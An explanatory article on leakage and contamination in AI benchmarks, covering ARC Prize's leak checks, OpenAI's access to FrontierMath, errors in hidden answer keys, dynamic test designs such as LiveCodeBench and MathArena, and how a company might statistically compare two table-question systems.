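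ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so if the semi-private score catches up with the public one over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This signal becomes ambiguous as models improve, because any gap also narrows when both scores approach 100%.

ARC Prize applies a stricter version of the check to outside teams' results on ARC-AGI-2, accepting them only if the two scores differ by at most three points. With 120 tasks in each set, the difference has a standard error of 6.5 points for a system that solves half of them. If the tasks were random samples, such a system would fail the check nearly two times in three even if it were equally good at both sets. Careful matching of the sets reduces this noise, but the three-point limit is still very tight for so few tasks.

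People who write, review or pay for a test can also leak it. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but gives them no access to its secret tasks. Epoch AI gave OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, access to many of the benchmark's problems and solutions.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported that the model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the public learned this only on the day of the announcement (Fortune, 2025). A contractor for Epoch AI then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

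According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions, except for a planned holdout. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. However, the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so systematically.

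Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it would still have an advantage over rivals, which had no access to the problems. A developer with access could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or study them and write similar ones for training.

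OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself. Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3, which was not the model OpenAI had demonstrated, and found a score of about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. Epoch AI says OpenAI's score may also have been higher because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing time or a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). The drop therefore doesn't show that access to the solutions had raised the score.

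Epoch responded with a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. OpenAI therefore can't copy the answers, but it could still practise on the statements. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish agreements on both.

Epoch AI set tighter rules for Tier 4, withholding from OpenAI both the statements and solutions of 20 of the 48 non-public problems in the first version. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). GPT-5.4 Pro later did better on the withheld problems too. There is no sign in these results that access helped, though the withheld problems may have been easier. Epoch AI says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

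*About FrontierMath* describes another Epoch AI project, a collection of unsolved problems whose answers cannot leak because nobody has them. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and a computer can check the solutions. But such a test cannot rank models if they all fail, as most did on the Erdős conjectures.

### Secret answer keys have errors too

Outsiders found the errors in BIRD's development set and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. They can't read the questions in a secret test, so its errors may survive longer. In an analysis of FrontierMath scores, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The version published in June corrected 135 of the original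 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

Epoch deserves credit for publishing these numbers, but its cautious assumption was too low by a factor of four. Expert authors and secrecy had not protected the answer key. Three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods, but they do not check every result. An auditor who could read the questions under a confidentiality agreement would offer better protection, though one more person would then have seen them.

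Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge technical failures. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch mostly counted these as wrong. Grok solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. Epoch disclosed the errors, so readers could see how uncertain the result was.

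Testing can also be expensive. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once and spend no more than $10,000 a run. All 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize reported on ARC-AGI-3 exceeded that cap, costing between $17,332 and $49,791 each and about $358,500 in total. At these prices, a small non-profit can't afford to repeat every run ten times to reduce the noise.

### Saturation of hidden tests

Akhtar and colleagues found that the four private benchmarks in their sample were about as saturated as the public ones, so they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful in the long term. The advice is reasonable, but four benchmarks are too few to establish it. Of all 60 benchmarks in the sample, 29 were saturated, so four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, that would therefore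 have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

The finding is also weak evidence on whether keeping a test hidden prevents inflated scores, because saturation and inflation are different problems. Suppose five models can truly solve 94 to 95% of a certain kind of question. Their scores on a hidden test will cluster near the maximum, which the saturation index counts as high saturation, although every score is accurate. If instead one model has memorised a public test and scores 99% while four others score 80%, the index is low even though the top score is badly inflated.

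The ARC Prize competition shows how quickly scores on a private test can approach the maximum. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. The winning programs can run offline and their code is public, so leaked tasks are an unlikely explanation. However, entrants could practise on hundreds of public puzzles in the same format, which keeping the test private does not prevent. The gain is real for this kind of puzzle, but it may be smaller for other kinds of reasoning.

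### One question in four dynamic designs

A dynamic test limits how long leaked questions can affect scores. The available designs would handle the WikiTableQuestions question "Which years have the most participating countries?" very differently.

| Design | What happens to the question | New gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, MathArena) | The makers wait for a new table, such as one on the 2028 Games, and ask about that | Depends on the new table |
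| Questions written to defeat a model (Dynabench) | A writer tries variations until a current model fails, such as "How many more countries took part in the second Athens Games than in the first?" | 201 − 14 = 187 |
| Updated facts (AntiLeak-Bench) | A program finds a related fact that has changed, such as who leads the International Olympic Committee, and supplies a current article | Kirsty Coventry instead of Thomas Bach |
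| Rewritten evidence (LastingBench) | The makers change Beijing's figure from 204 to 203 and ask the original question | 2012 only |

The simplest protection is to use new questions, since a model can't have trained on questions written after its training data was collected. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest websites and records their publication dates, so testers can use only those newer than a model's training data. LiveCodeBench found that the scores of DeepSeek's coding models dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward, around when the models' training data ended, while most other models' scores stayed steadier. A drop at that date is much better evidence of contamination than a low score on a new test, because there is no obvious reason for the problems to become harder exactly then.

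A dynamic test set gradually loses its protection against contamination if no new problems are added. LiveCodeBench's sixth release had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. A model trained in 2026 could have all of them in its training data.

Researchers at ETH Zurich run MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. The researchers compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME by converting each model's score into its rank among human contestants, since the two exams may not be equally hard. Most models did about 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than their rank on the 2025 exam implied. An early version of Alibaba's QwQ did nearly 60 points better.

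Each exam has 30 problems, so a 10-point gap for one model could easily be chance. A similar gap across most of the models is harder to dismiss, though they all answered the same problems and the conversion assumes that the two groups of contestants were equally able. A few of the 2025 problems also had close counterparts online before the competition, so even that exam was not entirely new. The method gives strong evidence that old scores were inflated, but a less precise estimate of how much.

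MathArena has since added competitions that require full proofs, along with Apex, a small set of problems that leading models had repeatedly failed. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% on Apex, compared with less than 2% for competing models. New competitions have not stayed hard for long either. Models earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

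LiveBench takes its questions from recent competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and a program grades the answers. When it launched in June 2024, no model reached 65%. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates as a way to delay saturation, but the best models on LiveBench have since all reached about 79%. New questions of the same kind can remove the advantage of memorising old ones without separating the best models' scores.

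Dynabench is designed to collect difficult questions. Facebook's AI researchers launched the platform in 2020, and the industry consortium MLCommons later took it over. A person writes a question, sees the model's answer immediately and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong. Other people then check that the question has a clear answer. Because the questions are written in rounds against successive models, Dynabench has no single current score comparable to LiveBench's.

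AntiLeak-Bench and LastingBench are procedures for producing tests, so their scores also depend on when someone runs them and on what source material. AntiLeak-Bench searches the dated records of Wikidata, a public database, for facts that have changed since a model's training, then automatically builds a question around a current Wikipedia passage. A model that ignores the passage gives the outdated answer, which makes its reliance on memory easy to spot.

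LastingBench takes an existing benchmark, finds the parts of a passage that trigger a memorised answer, and rewrites them so that the correct answer changes. In the Olympics example, a model that answers "2008 and 2012" is probably answering from memory instead of from the passage. But it could also have misread 203 as 204, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of memorisation.

### Objections to moving tests

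If the questions change between editions, a higher score may only mean that the latest edition was easier. Suppose model A scores 72% on the spring edition and model B scores 70% on the autumn edition. If a reference model that took both editions scored 75% in spring and 69% in autumn, the autumn questions were about six points harder, so B is probably ahead. A reference model can have unusual strengths, so several are better than one. Testing A and B on the same edition is better still, but companies sometimes withdraw old models, which makes this impossible.

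Automatic generation produces many questions cheaply, but they may all follow a narrow pattern. If a program makes m versions of each template and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on versions of the same template, n questions give about as much information as

n_eff = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

independent ones. With 100 templates, 50 versions of each and a ρ of 0.5, 5,000 questions are worth about 196. A program can produce another 5,000 overnight, but only new templates will increase that number much.

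Generated questions can also have wrong answers. Paraphrases usually keep the original answer, but value swaps like Wang's usually change it. Two of Wang's reviewers judged the same 200 altered questions and agreed only moderately (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even people find it hard to tell whether an edit has changed the answer.

Tables have an advantage here if each question comes with a database query. After changing a value in the table, a tester can rerun the query to get the new answer without human judgment. Squall supplies such queries for WikiTableQuestions, but a tester should leave out any query whose result on the original table disagrees with the stored answer, because a faulty query will still produce a faulty answer on the new table.

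A test built from questions that one model fails is biased against that model. Suppose A and B would each answer 80% of a set of candidate questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes. If the test includes only the questions A fails, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%, although they are equally good. Jason Phang and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial selection can penalise the model used as the adversary and change rankings. Apex has a milder form of this bias because it includes only problems that earlier models failed. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead may therefore come from the selection.

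The bias is smaller when the test makers use several models as adversaries and leave out those they plan to compare. Questions written to defeat one model can also remain useful for training a stronger one. In 2020, Max Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a reading model, on questions that it could not answer after training on SQuAD. It reached an F1 of 39.9 after training on questions written to defeat BiDAF, a much weaker system, and only 41.0 after training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself.

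Regular updates also take more work than test makers expect. LiveBench's makers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, but more than four months passed between its November 2024 and April 2025 releases. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* argues that writing and checking new tasks takes too much time and money for updates to keep pace with the best models. Tests built from competition problems are the main exception, because organisers write new problems every year anyway, but there is no similar source of new questions about company accounts.

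Finally, a result on a changing test is hard to reproduce. In November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as much text per FrontierMath problem and reran only a selection of recent, strong models. Two months later it corrected a faulty Tier 4 problem and let only models that had scored above 10% try again, so weaker models could not gain from the correction. It was sensible to limit reruns, but anyone comparing old and new scores now has to read the changelog first. Dated releases, such as LiveCodeBench's, largely solve this because anyone can go back to the version used for a published score.

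### Tests for table questions

LiveSQLBench, a benchmark for systems that write database queries, includes an open development set and a hidden test set in each release. The hidden set becomes the next release's development set. Outsiders can then check the old questions for errors, and developers can practise on them without affecting the new test. The benchmark's first version had 270 tasks on 18 new databases, and a larger one has 600 tasks on 22. A mistake in a hidden task can still distort the rankings until the next release.

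The related benchmark BIRD-CRITIC publishes its questions but sends solutions and test cases only by email, to keep them from web crawlers. This is easy to do and lets anyone inspect the questions. It offers less protection than a hidden test, because recipients can post the solutions online and developers can train on the questions using another model's answers.

Fewer held-out or dynamic test sets exist for systems that read a table directly. LiveBench includes tasks on recent public datasets, such as converting a table to another format or working out which columns two tables share. These skills are useful, but a model can convert a table perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about its contents, such as which years had the most participants. WikiTableQuestions contains such questions, but its test set is public and its tables come from old Wikipedia pages. A team that wants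 to test a model on questions about its own tables will usually need to build its own test.

### Choosing between two table-question systems

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems to answer staff questions about its sales tables. If both systems write queries, LiveSQLBench can help rule out weak candidates, but its databases may look nothing like the company's. For the final decision, the company should test both systems on its own recent tables that have never been online, using questions staff have really asked, without favoring ones that either system fails.

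The number of questions depends on the smallest lead that would affect the decision. If the systems get different results on a share d of the questions and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ, it needs about

n = ( 1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²) )² / δ²

With d = 15% and δ = 5 points, the test set needs 468 questions. If one employee spends 15 minutes writing each question and its answer, and another spends 15 minutes checking them, the work takes 234 hours. A company that would switch systems only for a ten-point lead needs about 116 questions, or 58 hours of work.

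The team should write a separate set of perhaps 100 questions for trying out prompts and table formats. After choosing the prompts, formats and scoring rule, it should run the final test under an agreement that neither provider will keep the data. Suppose model A alone is right on 45 questions and model B alone on 25. A leads by 4.3 points, and if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

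Before choosing A, the team should recheck the gold answer wherever the two systems answered differently, without knowing which system gave which answer. A wrong gold answer can affect the ranking only on these questions, so this takes far less work than auditing all 468. If the gold answer is wrong on 12 of A's 45 wins and B was right each time, B leads by 37 to 33, a difference luck could easily explain, and the company should choose the cheaper system. Both providers have now processed the questions, so the team should move them to its development set and write new ones before it tests a third system.
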